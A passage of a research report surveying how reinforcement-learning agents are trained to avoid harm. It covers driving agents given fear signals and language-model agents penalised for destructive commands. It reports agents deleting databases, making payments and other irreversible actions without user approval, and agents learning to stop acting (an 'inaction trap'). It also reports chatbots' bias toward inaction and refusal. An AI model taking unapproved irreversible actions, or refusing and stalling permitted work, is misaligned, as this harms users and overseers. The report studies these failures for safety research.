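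Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty can change which policy is best, because the agent never earns it back. Lipton and colleagues proved that the loss is small if the best policy rarely enters dangerous situations. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's loss per step is at most λ times the share of steps that the best policy spends in danger. If λ is 40, as in the hill game, and that share is 1 in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.04 points per step. A delivery van that passes parked trucks all day might spend a tenth of its time in situations that count as dangerous. With the same λ, the limit would be 4 points per step, which guarantees nothing because the van can earn at most 1.

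The researchers also tested the agent on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids* the fearful agent scored more and lost fewer lives, while in *Seaquest* it scored more but lost lives about as often. In *Freeway* the agent plays a chicken crossing a busy road, so it learned to fear being hit by a car rather than hitting a pedestrian.

### A reward learned from drivers' pulse

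An agent with intrinsic fear has to cause some catastrophes before its fear signal works. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) tried to get the signal from people instead. When a person is startled or anxious, blood vessels in the fingers narrow and each heartbeat sends less blood there. People who pretend to harm someone have a related reaction. In one recording, a driver's pulse began to shrink before the car hit a wall.

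Two men and two women, all licensed drivers, each spent about 20 minutes driving through a virtual maze of walls and ramps in search of the exit. A sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. This produced 101,734 video frames, each matched to a pulse height between 0 and 1, where a low value indicates stress. A neural network then learned to predict the pulse height from the image alone, and its prediction became part of the agent's reward:

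reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse height

The weight on the task reward is λ, and the weight on the predicted pulse is 1 − λ. Suppose that driving fast towards a wall has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.3, while driving slowly through open space has 0.2 and 0.9. With λ at 0.75, the fast option scores 0.675 and the slow one 0.375. With λ at 0.25, the scores are 0.425 and 0.725, so the agent slows down.

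McDuff and Kapoor trained agents on three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision took away 10 points and ended the attempt. On all three tasks, agents learned faster from a mixture of the task reward and a reward based on predicted pulse than from either alone. The best mixture varied somewhat, but a quarter task reward and three-quarters pulse reward worked well. When the task reward was too small, the agent hardly moved. It fell into the inaction trap, in which an agent keeps getting a high pulse reward by staying in a calm-looking place.

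Another way to avoid the trap is to reduce the fear signal over time. In another test on the speed task, the pulse made up the whole reward on the first attempt, half on the second, a third on the third, and so on. These agents went longer without a collision than those trained with the fixed mixture, especially early in training. But if the pulse reward eventually disappears, the agents may lose any caution that the task reward doesn't support.

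To check whether the network had only learned to measure how close the walls were, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a reward based on distance, 1 − e^(−distance to the wall). The agent trained on the predicted pulse earned more reward on the speed task and lasted longer before a collision. McDuff and Kapoor suggest that the network also captured other dangers, such as rolling the car by turning too fast. But the distance formula was a weak comparison. If the distance is in metres, the reward is already 0.95 at three metres from the wall, which gives a fast car little warning. A formula that included speed might have done as well as the pulse.

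The main results also come from agents trained with only one driver's pulse model. He was a 31-year-old man who found the task very stressful, and his pulse was the hardest to predict of the four drivers'. McDuff and Kapoor say the other drivers' models gave similar results.

The maze contained no people, so the drivers' stress could reflect danger to themselves, dislike of failing or the strain of steering, but not concern for a victim. HealthDay's *Passengers Brain Signals May Help Self Driving Cars Make Safer Choices* describes a later system that drives more cautiously when passengers' brain activity shows that they sense risk or feel stress. Like a driver's pulse, a brain signal that measures only stress doesn't show whose safety the person is worried about.

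### Fear as predicted harm plus uncertainty

In *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), He, Wu and colleagues modelled a fear signal on the amygdala, a part of the brain that triggers defensive reactions to threats. The signal combines expected harm with uncertainty, according to *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024), a summary by NTU, the researchers' university in Singapore. The project's code page, *FNI-RL* by TMIS-Turbo, lists five simulated traffic tasks, four of them turns or crossings at junctions without traffic lights. He and colleagues report that their agent performed about as well as 30 certified human drivers, and NTU says it did better than people at avoiding a vehicle that suddenly cut in.

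Hu, Mo and colleagues then combined fear with curiosity in *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The same lead researcher developed this into self-aware guided exploration (SAGE), the method used in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. SAGE starts with an agent that can already drive and uses fear to determine when the agent needs help.

First, several neural networks each predict what will happen if the agent takes a given action, including the chance of a safety violation such as a collision. SAGE averages their predictions and computes

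fear = β × predicted harm + (1 − β) × uncertainty

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. By feeding the predictions back into the networks, SAGE can also estimate fear a few steps ahead.

Next, SAGE compares what the networks predicted with what actually happened. It calls the size of the error curiosity. Large errors mean that the scene is unfamiliar, and they lower the amount of fear that the agent may tolerate:

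threshold = highest threshold − novelty × (highest threshold − lowest threshold)

Novelty is the recent error scaled between 0 and 1. When fear exceeds the threshold, an expert briefly takes control. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy.

For example, suppose β is 0.6 and the threshold ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. If the predicted chance of a collision is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, fear is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38. On a familiar road with a novelty of 0.1, the threshold is 0.57, so the agent keeps driving. On an unfamiliar road with a novelty of 0.9, the threshold is 0.33, so the expert takes over.

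The agent then learns to imitate the expert, weighting each example by e raised to the Q-value of the expert's action minus the Q-value of its own. The weight is 2.7 if the expert's action is rated 1 point higher and 0.37 if it is rated 1 point lower. Fear also limits what the agent learns from its rewards. The penalty for a collision is large enough, by the calculation described earlier, to outweigh anything the agent could gain before the collision.

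The fear signal could come too late or not at all for two reasons. Curiosity depends on past prediction errors, so the threshold cannot fall until the networks have made one. The uncertainty measure is also questionable, because it averages each network's uncertainty about its own prediction and ignores disagreement between networks. If one network predicts that a gap will widen by two metres and another predicts that it will shrink by two metres, each with an uncertainty of ten centimetres, the average uncertainty is still only ten centimetres. The researchers warn that fear may be inaccurate when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual.

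### Fewer collisions in hostile traffic

To test SAGE in dangerous traffic, the researchers altered 500 recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data so that surrounding vehicles caused more near-collisions, for example by cutting in front of the agent. The agents trained on 400 of these scenes. The table gives results for the other 100, averaged over five training runs. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

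| Method | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions in hostile traffic | Successful trips in hostile traffic | Average speed in hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| The 2023 method of He and colleagues | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% | 7.94 m/s |

SAGE drove about 5% more slowly than SAC in both kinds of traffic, so it did not avoid collisions by standing still. It did crash in about one in eight hostile scenes, which would be intolerable on a road. Those scenes are deliberately hard, however, so the rate is weak evidence about normal driving.

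The table cannot show how much of the improvement comes from fear, because SAGE also learned from an expert's emergency manoeuvres, which SAC never saw. SAC was also trained on the task reward alone, which subtracted only 1 point for a crash but 10 for leaving the road, so it had reason to hit a vehicle rather than swerve onto the verge. SAGE corrects this with a much larger collision penalty. A fairer test would give SAC the same penalty and expert examples, then add the fear signal separately.

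SAGE's fear signal did respond to change as intended. In another simulation, the agent practised one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to a second route with different roads and vehicles. Fear rose right after the switch, and the expert took over more often. Fear and takeovers then declined as the agent adapted.

The researchers also tried SAGE on a small wheeled robot in four indoor courses, two with fixed obstacles and two with a moving obstacle vehicle. The robot made 20 trips per course with each method. It completed all 80 trips with SAGE, compared with 47 with SAC, 58 with a conventional planner and 70 with a method that learns from human corrections. The robot averaged less than half a metre per second and met no people.

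The expert usually stopped when the obstacle vehicle cut across its path. After more training, the robot instead learned to steer behind the obstacle, which saved time. Near a person, this could be worse than stopping, because someone who sees a robot coming may step back into its new path.

### A person or a post

In SAGE's most relevant test, which resembles the crosswalk scene at the start of this report, a simulated pedestrian steps out from in front of a large truck stopped at the roadside. A standard agent hit the pedestrian early on and still had collisions after long training. SAGE's agent began cautiously, with help from the expert, which had learned from human drivers' demonstrations and corrections. It later drove more confidently while leaving more time before a possible collision.

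The agent cannot have learned concern for the pedestrian as a person, because nothing in its input identifies a person. It receives 36 distances, each to the nearest object within a 10-degree slice around the car, along with its speed and the distance and direction to its goal. A person and a post of the same width, standing in the same place, produce the same 36 distances. A bin rolling across the road at walking pace would also look the same as a pedestrian. The penalty is the same whatever the car hits, since every collision, including one with the truck, subtracts 10 points from the reward.

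Copying human drivers doesn't fully solve this problem. If the drivers gave people more room than posts, the agent could learn only the average of the two responses when a person and a post are at the same distance. Treating every object as a possible person would be safer, but the agent would then brake for plastic bags.

It is also unclear from this scene whether the agent expects a pedestrian or has learned where this one appears. Researchers could test this by having it drive past similar trucks in new places, most with nobody behind them, and checking whether it slows down only while its view is blocked.

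We can only tell whose safety an agent protects in scenes where different concerns lead to different actions. The table shows what three simple agents would do, assuming each can recognise people and estimate damage.

| Scene | Fears damage to itself | Fears every collision equally | Fears harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow gap between a person and a steel post | Keeps closer to the person | Stays in the middle | Keeps closer to the post |
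| A cardboard figure in its lane | Drives through it | Avoids it | Drives through it |
| It must hit either a person or an empty concrete barrier | Hits the person | Has no preference | Hits the barrier |

If the training reward penalises hitting people more than hitting objects, the right-hand column shows only that the training worked. A harder test would use kinds of victims absent from training, such as a wheelchair user or someone lying in the road. The simulator should also record damage to the car separately from injury to others, so that fear of damaging the car is not mistaken for fear of injuring someone. Before using a reward based on drivers' pulse, researchers would need to make the comparison suggested earlier, between drivers' pulse when passing people and when passing posts.

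### Training on other people's risk

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) comes closest to such an experiment. Each agent receives separate information about the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers trained the agents on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's data and tested them on 75 others.

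They estimate risk as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. The harm to each party depends on how much its speed would change:

change in A's speed = closing speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A driver who feared only for the car's occupants would have little reason to slow down for pedestrians.

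Li and Okhrin trained agents with limits on two kinds of cost. The "selfish" cost counts only risk to the agent's own vehicle. The "ethical" cost combines the average risk to everyone, how unequally that risk is shared, and the worst possible harm. With the strictest limit, the average risk to others was 0.099 for the selfish agent and 0.071 for the ethical one, compared with 0.398 for a standard agent trained with a simpler method and neither cost. The selfish agent therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the ethical agent's reduction in risk to others, without any explicit cost for harming them. Avoiding crashes protects everyone involved, at least when the other party is another vehicle.

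The ethical agent also imposed less risk than the selfish one at the two looser limits, but the results varied widely around these averages. In a simpler agent with no memory of recent moments, ethical training led to more risk for others than selfish training at all three limits. Including risk to others in the cost is evidently not enough if the agent can't learn from it.

Training was difficult partly because danger was rare, as it had been for Lipton and colleagues. The cost was close to zero at most moments, so Li and Okhrin made the agent revisit the experiences that its networks predicted least accurately, including those with unexpected costs. Without this step, the agent exceeded its cost limit during training.

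In one test scene, the agent followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent and two simpler versions of the new agent tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap, while the full ethical agent stayed behind. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single scene. The risk figures combine pedestrians and cyclists with vehicles, so we can't tell from them whether the agent took more care around people. Even the selfish agent lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian, so it was not purely self-protective.

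The ethical cost gives all road users the same weight, although Li and Okhrin note that a designer could give pedestrians and cyclists more. HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, describes a driving system with adjustable weights that could prioritize vulnerable road users in some countries and traffic flow in others.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured how much a car's own risk rises when it also considers the risk to others. They used a planner, which recalculates the route at each moment instead of learning a policy, so their results show what happens when a designer specifies concern for others directly. The planner minimised the risk to the car, the risk to others, or the average of the two, while also trying to make progress. In 683 simulated scenes, minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised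 the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others produced the highest total risk, because the car put itself in so much danger.

The planner also accounted for how well other drivers could predict the car. In one merging scene, it sped up and took a narrow gap when they had a good idea of what it would do, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they were less sure.

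## Training experiments with language-model agents

Language models learn from text that describes people, property and the ways they come to harm, so an agent built on one starts with more information than a driving agent that perceives only distances and can't tell a person from a post. The language-model agent also acts by writing text, such as a command that deletes a file, so a program or a second model can inspect each action before or after the agent takes it.

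### A conscience for text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. The player types short commands and earns points for solving puzzles. Harmful actions often don't affect the score and sometimes raise it. In expert-written walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

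To measure harm, students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking good and bad acts and rating the severity of each from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of its bad acts towards others in one attempt at a game.

The basic agent used a small language model to propose commands and Q-learning to choose among them. The researchers then added an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained on everyday moral judgements. The program phrased each proposed command as a sentence beginning with "I", and the second model rated how immoral it was. If the rating was high enough, the program subtracted 10 from the command's Q-value, which in practice banned the command. This is closer to action aversion than to outcome aversion, because the second model had no information about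 what the command led to.

The researchers compared this ban with a penalty of 0.5 in the training reward. They also tried both methods using the students' marks instead of the second model's judgements.

| Agent | Immorality per attempt | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Q-learning alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, second model's judgements | 2.15 | 3.68% |
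| Ban, second model's judgements | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, students' marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The ban cut immorality by 39% and barely reduced the agent's points. The paper also gives a figure of 64%, which doesn't match its own averages. The second model's poor moral judgement was the main limit. It answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly, and replacing its judgements with the students' marks removed nearly all the harm. The ban also reduced immoral acts from the start of training, so the agent did not have to learn that an act such as murder is bad by first committing it.

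In another version, the second model judged how pleasant a situation would be instead of whether an act was wrong. Total immorality was higher, at 2.44, but the gravest acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per attempt. That may make this version better for avoiding irreversible harm.

These agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so they rarely got far enough in a game for harmful acts to earn them points. The expert walkthroughs, which contain few unnecessary immoral acts, still had an immorality score of 14.12 by the end of a game. An agent that played well might therefore lose many more points by refusing to do harm.

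In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this trade-off in ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of 134 text games. They compared adding a conscience during training with steering a trained agent during play without changing it. At each choice, the steering method combines the agent's preferences with the output of a classifier that recognises one kind of harm, such as killing.

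| Agent | Points | Killings (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 102 |
| Steered during play, classifier has half the weight | 15.6 | 101 |
| Steered during play, classifier decides alone | 11.9 | 50 |

Steering at half weight reduced killings about as much as the conscience did but lowered the agent's score far more. An agent that trains with a conscience can look for harmless ways to score, whereas one steered only after training may keep pursuing a plan that requires acts it now avoids. With steering, though, a designer can change which harms the agent avoids without retraining it.

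### Rewards for acts and rewards for results

Researchers have also added moral rewards directly to the training of language models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. One agent lost points only for betraying a player who had just cooperated. Another earned the two players' combined payoff.

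The norm against betrayal carried over to other games of this kind. The agent trained on combined payoffs also kept cooperating in other games, even where cooperation led to a worse result. It had apparently learned a habit of cooperating, much like a cached value, rather than a way to work out what would help both players. Rewarding good outcomes may therefore still produce an agent that favors or avoids certain types of action.

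*Pedagogical Games*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, gives some evidence that training on games can reduce harmful behavior in other settings, although nothing irreversible happens in the games themselves. A language model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only after repeated public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model. Two-player games did not have this effect.

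*MoralReason* (2025) instead rewarded a model for reasoning according to a chosen moral theory. In unfamiliar scenarios, its score for agreement with utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, rose by 0.757, to 0.964. Its score for deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, rose by 0.450, to 0.657. So reinforcement learning can change a model's stated moral choices. But people's answers to written dilemmas only partly predict what they do, and the same may be true of models with tools.

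### Penalising the destructive command

OpenAI trains its coding models to avoid destructive actions, but Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe a method for doing so in enough detail to follow each step. They start from a common way of training agents, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and earns a reward only if an attempt passes a final test. Training compares each attempt with the others:

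advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward of the group

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to repair a program and deletes a database in one of them. The table separately shows the advantages from a reward of 1 for success and from a penalty of 1 for the deletion.

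| What happens | Success reward: attempt that deletes | Success reward: other attempts | Penalty: attempt that deletes | Penalty: other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four attempts fail | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| All four succeed | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Only the attempt that deletes succeeds | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

In the first two rows, the success reward has no effect on whether the agent deletes databases, but in the third it trains the agent to delete them. The penalty discourages deletion in every row, even when all the attempts fail, because some attempts contain the destructive command and others don't.

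Li and Shi express this through the variance, or spread, of the rewards within a group. If O is the success reward, Φ is the score for the agent's conduct and β is the weight on that score, then

variance of (O + βΦ) = variance of O + β² × variance of Φ + 2β × covariance of O and Φ

When every attempt fails, O does not vary, so the first and third terms are zero and the agent can learn only from differences in conduct.

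Before each action, a program applies a fixed set of rules to the state of the system and the command the agent has written. If the command is destructive, the program penalises the words of that command instead of the whole attempt. It can also give credit for a required precaution, such as reading a file before changing it. The method scales these penalties and credits separately from the success reward, so that neither overwhelms the other.

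Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types real commands into an isolated computer system. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, five times with each method.

| Average per attempt | Success reward only | Success reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

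With the penalty, the agent committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with nearly one for every productive action without it. The agent did not become safer by doing less, but some of its extra activity may come from the credits. Li and Shi acknowledge that in a related test on repairing software, they directly rewarded some of the behavior that increased.

That test is the clearest evidence that an agent can learn from total failure. An agent with 8 billion parameters fixed essentially none of the bugs under either method. When trained with only the success reward, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With penalties and credits, the number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the agent repeated errors and made untested edits less often. The credits did not reward avoiding those mistakes, so the penalties probably had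 an effect of their own.

The TerminalBench results leave open the hardest case, in which a destructive shortcut completes the task (the third row of the earlier example). An agent that fails nine tasks in ten has seldom found such a shortcut. In this case, a success reward and a penalty of equal weight cancel out on the destructive command, so the designer again has to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward. Li and Shi designed their penalties for rules that don't affect whether a task succeeds. They expect the benefit to last in more capable agents, but call for a test.

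The agents combined high success with almost no violations on simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, which shows that the two are compatible when a task can be completed without a violation. On TerminalBench, they averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, or about two for every three attempts. That would be far too many if each one destroyed the only copy of a file.

Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls and deals with customer service, and so has a commercial interest in showing that such agents can be trained to behave well. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction. Both facts make an independent replication more valuable, though neither shows that the results are wrong.

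### The inaction trap

A penalty can teach a weak agent to stop trying. Suppose an agent completes 10% of its tasks, earning 1 point for each, and commits an average of 3.7 violations per attempt. If each violation subtracts 0.1 points, an attempt scores 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27 on average, while doing nothing scores 0. If the agent could reduce its violations to 0.66 per attempt, an attempt would score 0.1 − 0.066 = 0.034, which is better than doing nothing. Whether the agent stops trying depends partly on whether it finds ways to work with fewer violations before it learns to do nothing.

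Li and Shi propose four rules for avoiding the trap:

| Rule | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Penalise specific acts that a program can check, never omissions or a lack of progress | An agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones |
| Keep rewarding success | With only a penalty for errors, an agent that proves theorems stopped succeeding in all three training runs |
| Give credit for the permitted alternative | Agents learned the rules more slowly and less reliably |
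| Make sure the agent sometimes tries the permitted alternative, and that it can't fool the check | The credit never arrives, or the agent earns it without behaving well |

The last rule matters because an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected document. No agent trained on rewards alone discovered these steps. With a single scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded every time on new examples.

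Rewarding success did not always keep agents from learning to avoid risky actions altogether. In simulated airline customer service, Li and Shi penalised agents for breaking general rules, such as confirming before making certain changes. These rules had little to do with which changes a customer was entitled to, and within a few rounds of training the agents stopped making risky changes. Agents trained with rules from the airline's actual policy continued to make them, but on average did no better than agents trained on success alone.

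*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of a similar problem with penalties for unnecessary tool use. If the penalties are strong early in training, the agent may avoid tools before it has learned when they help. This suggests starting with a weaker penalty. On a live system, that would allow more damage early on, so the early training should be done in a simulator.

Replacing the fixed rules with a model's judgement causes other problems. Li and Shi used a copy of the agent's own model to flag violations in customer-service tasks. It caught all of them, but about 6% of its flags were false. Agents trained on these judgements committed 0.94 violations per attempt and completed no tasks, while those trained with fixed rules committed 0.38 and completed a third. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) instead has a model judge compare two attempts at the same task. Its training tasks include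 harmful requests, harmless ones and some with both a safe and an unsafe solution, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

Penalising acts but never omissions treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, but the reason here is practical. A program can recognise a command that deletes a database much more easily than it can list everything the agent should have done. As a result, an agent that notices a failing backup and doesn't report it receives no penalty. Chatbots already show omission bias in moral dilemmas, and this kind of training does nothing to correct it. A designer could reward the agent for reporting such problems without penalising it every time it stays silent.

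### An aversion or a list of forbidden commands

Li and Shi's penalty produces a form of action aversion because it applies to the command rather than its result. Human action aversion is broader, extending to pretend attacks with rubber knives and perhaps to "doing harm" in general.

An agent can destroy a file by deleting it, replacing it with an empty one, or moving another file on top of it. If the rules cover only deletion, the penalty gives the agent no direct reason to avoid the other two, and the reward for success may encourage them. A language model might still generalise from deletion to the others, since people describe all three in similar terms. Li and Shi's violation counts can't show whether this happens, because they include only acts that the rules already cover.

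An experiment could separate the two possibilities by penalising some ways of destroying data and then counting how often the agent uses the others. If the unpenalised ways also became rarer, the agent would have learned more than a list of penalised actions. In a second test, researchers could tell the agent that it was working on a disposable copy. Hesitating there would waste the agent's time, although a person with a strong action aversion might still hesitate.

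Agents also have to stay cautious through later training. In Brennan and colleagues' small simulated learners, training that rewarded only completed tasks eventually eliminated obedience to a rule. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for full-sized language models. The researchers first trained agents to be safe on 144 tasks with simulated tools, then trained them only to be helpful. The agents kept 84% of the improvement in safety. The two results are compatible if the helpfulness training seldom rewarded harmful acts, because it would then have done little to train the agents to return to them. A language model scored the agents' safety, so the 84% figure depends on that model's scoring.

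### Unfamiliar tools and unclear requests

An agent that has learned to ask before deleting a calendar event should also ask before spending someone's money. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tests whether agents do this. Its simulated office has 18 tools for contacts, email, a calendar and a task list. Each tool has a hidden label showing whether it does something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program replays the agent's actions and uses the labels to check whether the agent got the user's approval before doing anything irreversible.

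The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on worked examples of good conduct. On familiar kinds of office task, the main model's success rate rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, it took 94 irreversible actions without approval in 498 tasks, and afterwards it took none. It also learned not to ask when users said there was no need to check before cancelling something. Its success rate in those cases rose from 32% to between 96% and 100%, depending on the version.

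The researchers then gave the models an online shop with 17 unfamiliar tools, some of which could make payments, cancel orders or request refunds. The instructions still required the models to confirm before taking any irreversible action.

| Training | Irreversible actions without approval, in 547 tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7 | 74.4% |
| Worked examples | 24 | 82.6% |
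| Worked examples with labels visible and some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% |
| Worked examples, including declining when the needed tool is missing | 42 | 77.9% |
| Worked examples, including declining when the tools on offer don't fit | 64 | 73.9% |
| Worked examples, then pairs of good and bad actions | 5 | 67.1% |

Training made the main model better at shopping but less careful with money. The original model usually asked before paying. Every version trained only on worked examples bought items without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks that the researchers checked for this failure. The agent sometimes paid a second time when the user objected to the wording of its answer.

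The model had apparently learned to confirm when it saw the names of the office tools, rather than when an action was irreversible. To counter this, the researchers showed the labels to the model and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples. Unapproved actions fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest renaming every tool in every example, or adding another kind of work to the training.

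Training on pairs of good and bad actions produced the most careful agent in the shop, but that agent completed 67.1% of tasks, compared with 83.7% for a version given the same amount of extra training without the bad examples. Two other methods of training on bad actions also lowered success, and the resulting agents each took 16 unapproved actions.

The agents also failed to ask which person the user meant when a task gave only a first name that two contacts shared. Every version of the main model, trained or not, scored zero on these tasks. One trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting-scheduling tasks. The office examples had shown agents asking for missing details, but never asking which of two people the user meant. Training on pairs that marked guessing as a mistake did not correct this.

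Asking for approval helps only if the question makes clear which item the agent will act on. The simulated user approved every proposal it recognised, even one to act on the wrong item, and the checking program counted that as approval. A real user might also agree to "delete the budget meeting" without realising that there are two. In 12 of 29 tasks, one trained version deleted the wrong event of two with the same title.

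Three smaller or weaker models from other families also took more unapproved irreversible actions in the shop after training, going from between one and two to 6, 39 and 45. But before training they had completed at most 14% of the shopping tasks, so they had seldom got far enough to spend money.

One of the three, Falcon3-3B, fell into the inaction trap without any penalty. After training that included examples of declining when a tool was missing, its average number of tool calls per shopping task dropped from 6.20 to 0.01. It took no unsafe actions in the shop, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

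## Whether a machine should treat doing harm as worse than allowing it

Training that penalises an agent for destructive commands, but never for failing to prevent harm, teaches it to treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. Chatbots already show a similar tendency, although much of what researchers have measured is a preference for doing nothing rather than a reluctance to cause harm.

### Omission bias in chatbots

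*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's moral decisions with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, the models and 285 people considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

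404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

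A second study, with 474 people, found the same preference for inaction, and most of the models also tended to answer "no". A third, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Asking whether to refrain from an action, rather than whether to take it, shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call.

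Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where these tendencies come from. One had only learned to predict text, one was further trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, which counts against the idea that chatbots simply copy omission bias from human writing. People who rate a chatbot's answers during training probably see only one wording of each question, so they can't notice that the advice flips with the wording. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

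### Tests of newer models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models on many more dilemmas, each written in two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. To favor killing the deer in both versions, a model must answer "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version but lets the friend kill it in the second, and the researchers count this as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

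They began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas and had a language model answer them in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept the 218 on which at least two philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The table gives results for some of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
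| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction both times in a quarter of the dilemmas and action both times in another quarter, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than either column alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly leans towards inaction, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o lean slightly towards action, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans strongly towards action. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in the 2025 study, so a model's apparent bias depends on the dilemmas and the method of scoring.

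Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in each of three families, and the larger model showed less omission bias every time. The sharpest drop was in Llama 3.1, from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion. However, the way they selected dilemmas raises these figures. The eight models in the main test averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas but 17% on a random sample from the whole collection. The researchers tested no people, so we can't tell from these results whether newer models are still more biased than humans.

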